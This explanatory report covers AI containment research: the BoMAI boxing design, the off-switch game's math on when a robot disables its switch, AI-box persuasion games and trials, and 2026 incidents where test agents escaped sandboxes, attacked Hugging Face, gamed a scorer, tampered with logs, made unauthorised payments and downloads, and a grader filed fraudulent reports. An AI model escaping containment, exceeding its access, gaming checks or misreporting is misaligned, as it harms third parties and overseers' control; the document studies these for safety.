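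Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each theory's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory it needs and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, a theory that needs ten extra units of memory starts with 1/1,024 of the weight it would otherwise have. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward has to model those events during the episode, so it should need more memory than one in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens.

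The main theorem is that BoMAI will probably become permanently unambitious, meaning that from some point on it will use only theories in which its actions cannot affect the current reward through the outside world. The probability of this approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Another theorem shows that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes so that it can learn. These episodes become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to become far better than the mentor, but do not prove it.

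The safety result depends on several conditions, some of which are built into the design.

| Condition | Why it matters | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| BoMAI considers the true theory of the world, and of how its mentor behaves, from the beginning | It cannot learn a theory that it never considers | Considering enough theories would require simulating whole worlds, which is far beyond any real computer |
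| Any accurate theory that makes outside power useful needs more memory than the true one | The preference for low memory would not otherwise remove such theories | A dangerous theory might turn out to be compact |
| No information leaves the room during an episode | BoMAI could otherwise use the outside world to increase its current reward | BoMAI might find a route that the designers did not know about |
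| Nobody has tampered with the computer | BoMAI might otherwise run a different program or receive different rewards | A fault, an intruder or a dishonest operator could change it |
| BoMAI wants only the current episode's reward | Longer-term aims could make power outside useful | Developers might fail to give a real system such a limited aim |

Cohen and colleagues offer a little evidence for the condition about memory. They found that, among AI agents that had performed well on a public set of simulated tasks, those in larger environments used more memory. This fits the idea that a bigger world takes more memory to represent, but it is far from a test of the theories of an AI that understands human society.

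The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn quite early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but they acknowledge that this argument is informal. If BoMAI learned these things in the opposite order, it might become safe too late to protect the operator.

Even after it became unambitious, BoMAI might not be honest. Its answers would need to convince the operator, but they would need to be correct only if he could tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this kind of deception dangerous, because people could find the mistakes and try again. They suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best arguments against its proposal, which would help the operators judge the next one. This could work well for a mathematical proof. But people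 might discover a mistake only after it had harmed millions, as with an oracle's false answer about a vaccine.

BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could act outside only through the operator, so he could defeat the threat by doing nothing when he left. This works only if he recognises which of his actions would carry out the threat.

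The room would be much less effective with a different AI inside. A system that aimed to have power in ten years could persuade the operator to take its ideas out of the room. BoMAI has no reason to do this because it aims only for a reward that it must receive before the operator leaves. Cohen and colleagues could write this aim into their theoretical algorithm, but developers of neural networks cannot do the same. Melo and colleagues point out that a large model might appear to pursue the intended aim during training and then pursue another one after deployment.

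### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell's example of the hotel-booking robot is a version of a model from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. As before, the robot can act, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off, which is worth 0. In this model, acting can include disabling the off switch first.

Suppose the robot thinks that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the average result is:

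0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If she always makes the right decision, she will allow the plan when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

If she is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, and the robot should still leave the switch alone. If she is wrong 40% of the time, waiting and acting are both worth 2. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot would serve her better by disabling the switch.

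The robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. As it becomes more confident that the plan is good, she has to be more reliable:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which waiting is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

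Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of its plan's value would be willing to defer only to a human who made no mistakes. Refusing to defer may be reasonable for some machines. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

They also work out a more general formula. Suppose that the robot's estimate of the plan's value *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is:

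Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth *U*, and π′(*U*) is how quickly that probability rises as the plan gets better. Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is very uncertain and her decisions respond strongly to the quality of the plan. If she pressed the switch at random, her decisions would carry no information about the plan, so π′ would be 0 and waiting could never be an advantage.

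Designers cannot solve this problem just by making a machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A superintelligence with a vast number of options might therefore be much less useful if designers made it more uncertain than its evidence justified.

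The model also covers only one decision, and the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from what she does with the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn her wishes from those sources and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this as an important limitation.

The switch works in this game because of the robot's beliefs and goals. The human cannot stop the robot from disabling the switch, so she relies on it to treat her decision as useful information about its goal. A robot that wanted only to make as many paper clips as possible would learn nothing about its goal from her decision, and being switched off would prevent it from making more. Cutting the power to an escaped system is a separate problem, because it has to work even if the system does not want to stop.

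Physical barriers could still strengthen the robot's reason to wait. If disabling the switch reduced the robot's payoff by 1, acting without permission in the original example would be worth 1 instead of 2. The robot would then wait for anyone who was wrong less than 50% of the time, up from 40%. But the same barrier would matter much less if more was at stake. If the plan were worth +1,000 or −1,000, the barrier would raise the acceptable error rate only from 40% to 40.1%.

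## Experiments with human gatekeepers and overseers

The evidence on whether human gatekeepers would keep refusing to release an AI is mostly indirect. In role-playing games, a person playing the AI has sometimes talked the gatekeeper into releasing it. In controlled trials, real AI systems have changed people's opinions more than expert human persuaders did, but none of the participants had a duty to refuse. Other studies have looked at how often people notice mistakes in a machine's advice.

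### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky devised a game to answer people who thought developers could keep an AI in sealed hardware and talk to it safely through a single channel. One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, and they exchange typed messages for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. Otherwise the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum.

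Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let him out. He would play only against people who wanted to use a box to contain a superhuman AI and who said they could not imagine how even such an AI would persuade them to let it out.

He later made an exception for three people who were mainly curious and had offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first of these games, lost the next two, and then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. Overall, he won three of his five games.

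The only agreed rules in the first two games were secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky later wrote a fuller set. Some of these rules make the gatekeeper's job harder than it would be in a real laboratory, while others make it easier.

| Condition of the game | Player it helps | How a real arrangement could differ |
|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up | AI | Staff could end a conversation whenever they liked |
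| The AI player decides how any test in the story turns out, such as whether a cancer cure works | AI | Staff could carry out the test themselves |
| One gatekeeper decides alone and cannot consult friends | AI | A release could require several people to agree |
| Only a deliberate release counts, so the AI cannot win by a trick | Gatekeeper | A real system could take advantage of a mistake |
| The AI player is human and has only a few hours | Gatekeeper | A superintelligence could be far more capable and talk to staff for years |

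### What the games can show

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Five games are too few to establish a success rate. Even if he had chosen the gatekeepers at random, three wins would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers from a small community interested in superintelligence, and they may not resemble the staff of an AI company.

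Outsiders cannot check how Yudkowsky won, because neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. He wanted to stop sceptics from reading the conversation and deciding that they would have resisted. This concern is reasonable, but the secrecy also means that nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to draw attention to the dangers of AI, or did not try very hard.

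The gatekeepers' motives seem to have mattered. The one who lost a high-stakes game later wrote that he had tried not to care about the money, because he wanted to see how the AI player would try to persuade him. He doubted that the AI player could win against a gatekeeper with a real reason to refuse, such as money or status outside the game. The AI player's two later losses fit that explanation, although two games are too few to confirm it.

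Real gatekeepers would have much more at stake than money, but they might still release the AI. In the games, the gatekeeper gains nothing by letting the AI out. The staff of a real laboratory might believe that their system could cure diseases or defeat a rival country, which would give them powerful reasons to release it.

Other people have played the game since. In the forum post *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer describes losing an exhausting game to a housemate called Ra after about four hours of typing from separate rooms. No money was at stake. The engineer already believed that a real superintelligence could escape, but had been certain that no human playing the AI could win.

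Some readers of the post were unconvinced. One offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could persuade him to open the box. Anyone with better than about a one-in-eleven chance of persuading him would profit on average by accepting. Another reader had won as the gatekeeper without reporting it, and suspected that others had too. If players tend to publish only surprising results, the public record will make gatekeepers look weaker than they are.

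A human plays the AI in these experiments, which limits what they can show. If a person can talk a gatekeeper into releasing the AI, a superintelligence could probably do so under the same rules, since it could at least copy the person. But a superintelligence might succeed where a person fails, so a gatekeeper's win is little reason for confidence. A win for the AI player is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because every gatekeeper knows that there is no dangerous machine on the other end.

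### AI against expert persuaders

Controlled trials avoid several of these problems by using real AI systems, large samples and comparison groups. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reports the four most demanding trials, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They published their plans for each trial before collecting the data.

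In the first three trials, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. They did not know which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Conversations usually lasted about 14 minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave most of the human persuaders strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted on which proposals they expected to argue for best.

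| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of conversations in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
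| Professional canvassers | 19 | Received the topics a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI systems changed people's agreement by about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In the first two trials, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each human persuader was, and nobody's estimate was higher than the average for AI.

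Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and study their earlier conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI in the same trial and found that the AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after. The debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Limiting the AI did more to reduce its lead than training the humans did. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote almost 300 words nearly instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They think its advantage came mainly from how much information it could provide in a short time.

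This result gives some support to restricting an oracle to very short answers, an idea Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered in 2012. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and a superintelligence might do much more with 50 words than these models could.

In the fourth trial, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

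Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people from the first three trials rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people from the fourth trial a new £1 bonus, and found no remaining effect on what they donated.

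*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study of an older model, found a narrower advantage. Salvi and colleagues assigned 900 people to short online debates against another person or GPT-4. In some debates, they gave the opponent basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had about 81% higher odds of increasing the participant's agreement than a human without them. If the human succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 64% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4's lead over humans was too small to distinguish from chance.

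### The difference between an opinion and a broken rule

An average opinion change of 13 points cannot be converted into a probability that a gatekeeper would release an AI. Someone who agrees a little more with a policy, or gives away part of an unexpected bonus, breaks no rule and risks almost nothing, while a gatekeeper who releases an AI might lose their career and could endanger everyone. The gatekeeper would also know that the other party was an AI, and would have been trained in why the rule existed, with colleagues to remind them of it.

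Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious about similar comparisons. They cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes could be unrelated to its effects on behaviour, and they think results for larger donations or voting decisions might differ from those for a £1 bonus. Their participants had also chosen to take online surveys, and people who would avoid conversations with AI might react differently.

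Prisons are a closer comparison to a gatekeeper's job. One reader of the software engineer's post argued that prisoners and staff play a version of the AI-box game every day, and that the prisoners nearly always lose. Another, who works in a hospital system, replied with two cases in which prisoners escaped their escorts during medical treatment. Institutions can evidently train people to resist persuasion most of the time. But prisons can tolerate an occasional escape because the police usually catch the prisoner, and nobody knows whether the police could catch a superintelligence.

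An AI gatekeeper is also in a worse position than the participants, who talked to a stranger for a few minutes. A gatekeeper might work with the same system for years and come to trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and that nobody has tested whether repeated conversations with an AI increase its influence.

AI's influence faded over several months, but that might not help much either, since a gatekeeper could open the box on the same day they were persuaded. A compulsory delay would give people time to reconsider. The follow-up does not show how long the delay would have to be, because it measured opinions no sooner than five months later.

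An AI would also need to succeed only once. Suppose, for illustration, that ten gatekeepers can each release a system alone, and that each has an independent 5% chance of giving in during a year. The chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If three particular gatekeepers all had to agree, the chance would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The second figure is probably far too low, because an argument that convinced one member of a team might convince the others. How an organisation combines its gatekeepers' decisions therefore matters more than how well the average gatekeeper resists persuasion.

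### Noticing errors in machine advice

A gatekeeper who never agrees to release the AI can still fail by approving a harmful answer that looks correct. The participants in the persuasion trials were poor at spotting false statements. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in the conversations and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share that were inaccurate and whether participants felt that their partner had lied. But nobody had asked the participants to look for errors, and most had no special knowledge of the subject.

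Experts who are responsible for the final decision also miss errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy fell from about 82% to about 46%.

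These radiologists had the scan and years of training in reading such scans, while the people checking a superintelligence's design for a new drug might have no comparable knowledge. A system that wanted to deceive them could also choose the errors they were least likely to notice. Nobody had chosen the wrong suggestions in the mammography study for this. But the radiologists had no reason to suspect the machine of working against them, and gatekeepers who expected deception would probably look more carefully, at least at first.

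In experiments where weaker AI models or non-expert people judge the answers of stronger systems, the judges can often do better than guessing, but their accuracy varies greatly with the task and tends to fall as the gap in ability grows.

### A better test of gatekeepers

A more realistic experiment would use a real AI system and, as gatekeepers, people who do similar work, such as security staff or the engineers who decide when a model is ready for release. The researchers would train the gatekeepers, give them a clear rule and pay them a bonus they would hate to lose. The gatekeepers would also be given reasons to break the rule, such as an urgent problem the system could solve faster with more access. The release would have to be harmless, but the gatekeepers should not be able to tell.

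The experiment should last for weeks of ordinary work, because gatekeepers who know they are in a two-hour contest will be unusually alert. One group would work with a system that was trying to get out. A second would work with a system that was not, so that researchers could measure how often people broke the containment rule without being pressed to. A third would work with skilled human persuaders in the AI's role, to test whether the AI was any more dangerous than a persuasive person.

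In 2002, Yudkowsky suggested several useful variations that he did not have time to try. In one, all or a majority of a committee must agree to release the AI. In another, the gatekeeper can physically free the AI but is not authorized to. In a third, the AI can win by tricking people into accepting something that would set it free, and an independent judge decides whether it has done so. This last one is especially relevant because most gatekeepers would spend far more time approving useful work than considering requests for freedom.

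The researchers could keep the conversations private without asking everyone to trust the players. A reader of the software engineer's post proposed having an independent person read the transcript and publicly answer a few questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe. Researchers would also need to announce every game in advance and report all the results, including games in which the gatekeeper just said no.

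Such an experiment would be expensive, and even perfect results would leave a lot of doubt. If 100 gatekeepers all refused, the researchers could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 3% under the same conditions. Ethics would also limit the experiment, because participants would have to consent to serious attempts at manipulation without knowing when they would happen. And the researchers could only use an AI that already existed and was safe enough, so a team that resisted it every time might still give in to a superintelligence with strategies that no human could foresee.

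## Containment failures at AI developers in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies found that their systems had broken into places they had no permission to enter. In the best-documented case, in July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face, without needing to persuade a human gatekeeper to release them. The agents were far from superintelligent and people regained control, but OpenAI misread an early warning, and it discovered some other incidents only months later.

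### The attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, reported an intrusion into its data processing systems and said it suspected an AI agent acting on its own. According to KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Hugging Face did not learn until the following week that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the incident had happened during one of its model evaluations. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable model that it was still testing internally.

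OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for this test of their hacking ability and relied on isolation instead. Each agent had its own sandbox, an environment designed to stop a program from affecting anything outside it. The agents should have been unable to reach the internet or communicate with each other, but they did both.

Much of the public timeline comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) summarises the complaint, which gives these dates:

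| Date | What happened, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool warns that agents are looking for weaknesses in their environment. OpenAI takes this for part of the test and lets it continue |
| 4 July | A service fails. OpenAI repairs it and restarts the tests three days later |
| By 9 July | Agents have set up a forum to coordinate their work and have regained access to the internet |
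| 9–16 July | About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the forum carry out 17,600 actions against Hugging Face |

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI detected at least one escape before the attack but did not stop the tests. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage. No court has tested these allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

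If the dates are right, OpenAI's public announcement came 24 days after the first warning and 12 days after the agents regained access to the internet. The warning was easy to misread because OpenAI had asked the agents to look for weaknesses, which made it hard to tell a real escape attempt from the assigned work.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident.

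METR found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents took four hours to find a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working together on how to make the automatic scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

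METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Outsiders had at first thought the agents were after the answers. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, compared them to a student who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key.

Either way, the agents were trying to do well on a test, not to take over the world. Their behavior is better evidence for instrumental convergence than OpenAI's earlier hide-and-seek experiment, because they sought access to real computers that their developer wanted them to leave alone. But it doesn't show that they would seek enough power to disempower humanity, which Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe must show.

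Some experts objected to saying that the agents had "gone rogue". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told reporters that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the agents had followed their instructions. Shea-Blymyer replied in effect that nobody had directed the attack. Both points can be true, since OpenAI is responsible for the conditions it created but never asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Its barriers should have stopped the agents regardless of why they attacked.

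Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, suspects that earlier training taught the models to cheat. If a scoring program fails to detect a successful cheat, it rewards the cheating, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. If he is right, the attack was partly a failure of alignment, and containment would have had to make up for a mistake the developer did not know it had made, which is when people would need containment most.

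### Incidents that OpenAI discovered later

In September OpenAI began to publish reports of other incidents, starting with six in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that covered behaviour from the previous six months. By mid-October the list had grown to 19, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The earliest incident was in January and the latest on 6 October, but most happened in May or June.

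In one of the cases OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. In another case, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, but it decided the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI did not discover the payment until September.

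In both cases, the models had raised ethical questions and carried on anyway. This makes GPT-4o's refusal, in conversation, of a monstrous plan to cure cancer less reassuring than Thorstad found it.

Some of the automated overseers also failed. The AI model that graded the hospital research did not consistently flag the unauthorised download, and marked some of the responses as correct. In the incident on 6 October, a grader model tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. Carlsmith's warning about untrusted overseers was mainly about superintelligence, but developers already have to monitor the AI models they use as overseers.

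OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. California's complaint mentions the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government sites, among others. Inc. Russia reports an allegation that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents. In some of these cases, agents allegedly gained access to employees' personal data.

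The complaint also alleges that some groups of agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator permissions on critical systems. This allegation matters even more for containment, which assumes that people control the developer's computers. A system that can change those computers may be able to remove its own limits.

California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. Katz's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026) describes them as escapes from containment, but losing control of an agent could also mean that it misused access it already had.

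Calculating a failure rate from the 80 incidents would also require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. The rate would be one in ten if it ran 800 tests and one in a thousand if it ran 80,000. The lower rate would be much more reassuring about any single test, but there would still have been 80 incidents, and a superintelligence might need only one opportunity to escape.

### Cases at other developers

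OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit seemed to single out his company for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. There is some support for this, as KPBS reports that Anthropic and Meta have both found that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during evaluations that the company had set up wrongly. The evaluations went back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose the breaches until the end of July.

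In a milder case, the AI company Cohere said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA. The attempt was not itself an escape, and catching it in a sandbox may mean that the sandbox worked.

OpenAI's longer list of incidents does not prove that it is worse at containment than its competitors, because a company that searches its old records and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither. Anthropic and Meta also had cases, so the failures are hard to attribute to one company's practices.

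### Pauses in training and testing

In August OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

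On 20 September an agent escaped during another training run. Five days later OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. California claims that the pause lasted only five days and that the work had resumed by 1 October.

The pauses show that a developer can stop valuable work when it believes the danger is serious enough, but not that it would stop for as long as a much harder safety problem required. A few days might be enough to fix a faulty network, but probably not to find out whether a superintelligence could be trusted.

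OpenAI has also delayed products. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards, and its new requirements slow down model releases in general. Such delays are better evidence of willingness to accept costs than a short pause, though OpenAI could keep selling its earlier models in the meantime.

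### Safety cases and offline training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that these documents should ideally become safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, about the risks of a system. Other industries already use safety cases for systems such as aircraft and nuclear power plants.

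OpenAI's proposal for safer training covers alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends repeatedly attacking the sandboxes with models from the training run to find gaps, and keeping records that agents cannot alter. It also recommends a system that calls a person and automatically pauses the run if it detects a serious problem.

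A safety case could reduce the need to take containment on trust, because the developer would have to explain why its barriers should hold and what it would do if they failed. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation. New abilities can appear each time a model becomes more capable, whereas the physics of flight is the same for a larger aircraft.

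By November OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. It adds barriers around each model and the whole group of computers, and has teams of its strongest models try to get past them. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, so it also uses alignment and monitoring in case one protection fails.

Testing a barrier with the strongest available models is sensible but, as with Carlsmith's prisoner Bob, one model's failure to escape is limited evidence about whether a more capable one would. If each new model were only slightly better than the last, developers could at least find many weaknesses before they faced a superintelligence.

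### How quickly people noticed

OpenAI's monitoring seems to have improved considerably during the year. The dates below combine its disclosures with California's complaint.

| Incident | When people noticed |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised cryptocurrency payment on 26 June | In September |
| Attack on Hugging Face in July | OpenAI misread a warning on 27 June. Hugging Face reported the intrusion in mid-July |
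| Escape during training on 20 September | The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later |

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the new system. One layer looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine that model's reasoning and actions, and alert a person if necessary. When OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records from July, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

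That would have given staff more than a day to stop the attack. But the replay was an easier test than a new incident, because OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. The replay also measured only the time to an alert, not whether staff would respond correctly. In June, the monitoring had produced a warning, but the tests continued because people misunderstood it. The September escape is better evidence of how well monitoring works, since the system caught something new and a person responded almost immediately. However, the agent escaped even though OpenAI had tightened its isolation the month before.

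Good monitoring might work less well against a system trying to avoid it. Many of these agents wrote down their thoughts, including doubts about whether to continue. A superintelligence might be able to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, or do enough damage in 15 minutes that the quick response would not matter.

### Who gets to investigate

Most of the public evidence about the incidents comes from the companies that had them. Hugging Face discovered the July attack independently, but outsiders often cannot tell why an agent acted as it did without access to the developer's models and records. METR's investigators had some of this access, although OpenAI could redact parts of their report. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the report.

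METR wants future investigations to go further, with investigators able to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They could also remove parts of the training data to see whether those parts caused the problem. This would help test Bengio's explanation, which nobody can confirm just by reading what the agents did in July.

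In November OpenAI announced a trial programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to some of its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a company's defences would help an attacker. But inspectors who see only what the company allows may miss incidents that it has not noticed or would rather not discuss.

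California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. He is asking for damages and a court order to change the company's conduct. He also complains that OpenAI answered an official demand for information with a 14-page letter about matters it had already disclosed. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. The leading AI companies have signed an agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly, but it is not legally binding.

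### From these agents to a superintelligence

The July attack involved systems with reduced safeguards, so it is weak evidence about how ordinary customers' AI systems behave. It is still useful evidence about containment, because it shows what happened when a developer relied on a barrier to hold systems that might misbehave. OpenAI had removed some of the other protections because it expected the isolation to work.

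It is less clear whether the failure reveals a basic limit of containment or just poor security. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. Better monitoring might have prevented the attack, and there may have been other mistakes that competent engineers could correct. This suggests that the technical problem may be solvable, but a plan that could work if carried out carefully may still fail if a leading company neglects precautions that its own researchers recommend.

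The fact that people regained control also offers only limited reassurance. The agents were trying to succeed in a test and, as far as anyone has reported, were not trying to survive outside it or prevent people from stopping them. OpenAI did not learn of three of the June incidents until August or September, so it cannot have stopped them at the time in response to an alarm. Those incidents apparently ended without causing a disaster, but that does not show that people stopped them.

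In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning that "might be the last one we get". The September and October incidents were further, smaller warnings. But if obvious failures become rarer as systems improve, as Carlsmith fears, a period with fewer known incidents could mean either that containment has improved or that detection has fallen behind.

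### Selling systems with access to the outside world

Outside the laboratory, companies do almost the opposite of boxing. OpenAI sells Codex, an agent that writes and changes software, including on customers' own computers. By March 2026, more than 2 million people used it every week. Customers who want it to repair their software must give it some control over that software.

OpenAI says it isolates models most strictly in training, when it is least sure about their alignment, and relies more on alignment and other controls once they have wider access. This approach is reasonable for current systems and somewhat like Carlsmith's proposal to learn from weaker AI before trusting stronger AI. But it makes strict containment mostly a temporary stage before a model becomes a product. OpenAI's proposed guidelines for safety cases do not cover deployment.

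In July 2026, OpenAI was trying to keep a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards inside a sandbox, while customers could already use the same model with more safeguards. The sandbox could therefore protect the public only from the version inside it, and safety from the released version depended on that version's safeguards.

OpenAI has also given selected customers in a restricted programme access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model that had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser. Limiting who can use the model is a form of containment. The ability to find such flaws can be dangerous, but it may also help make the browser safer. A company that locked the model away completely would lose the security benefits as well as the revenue.

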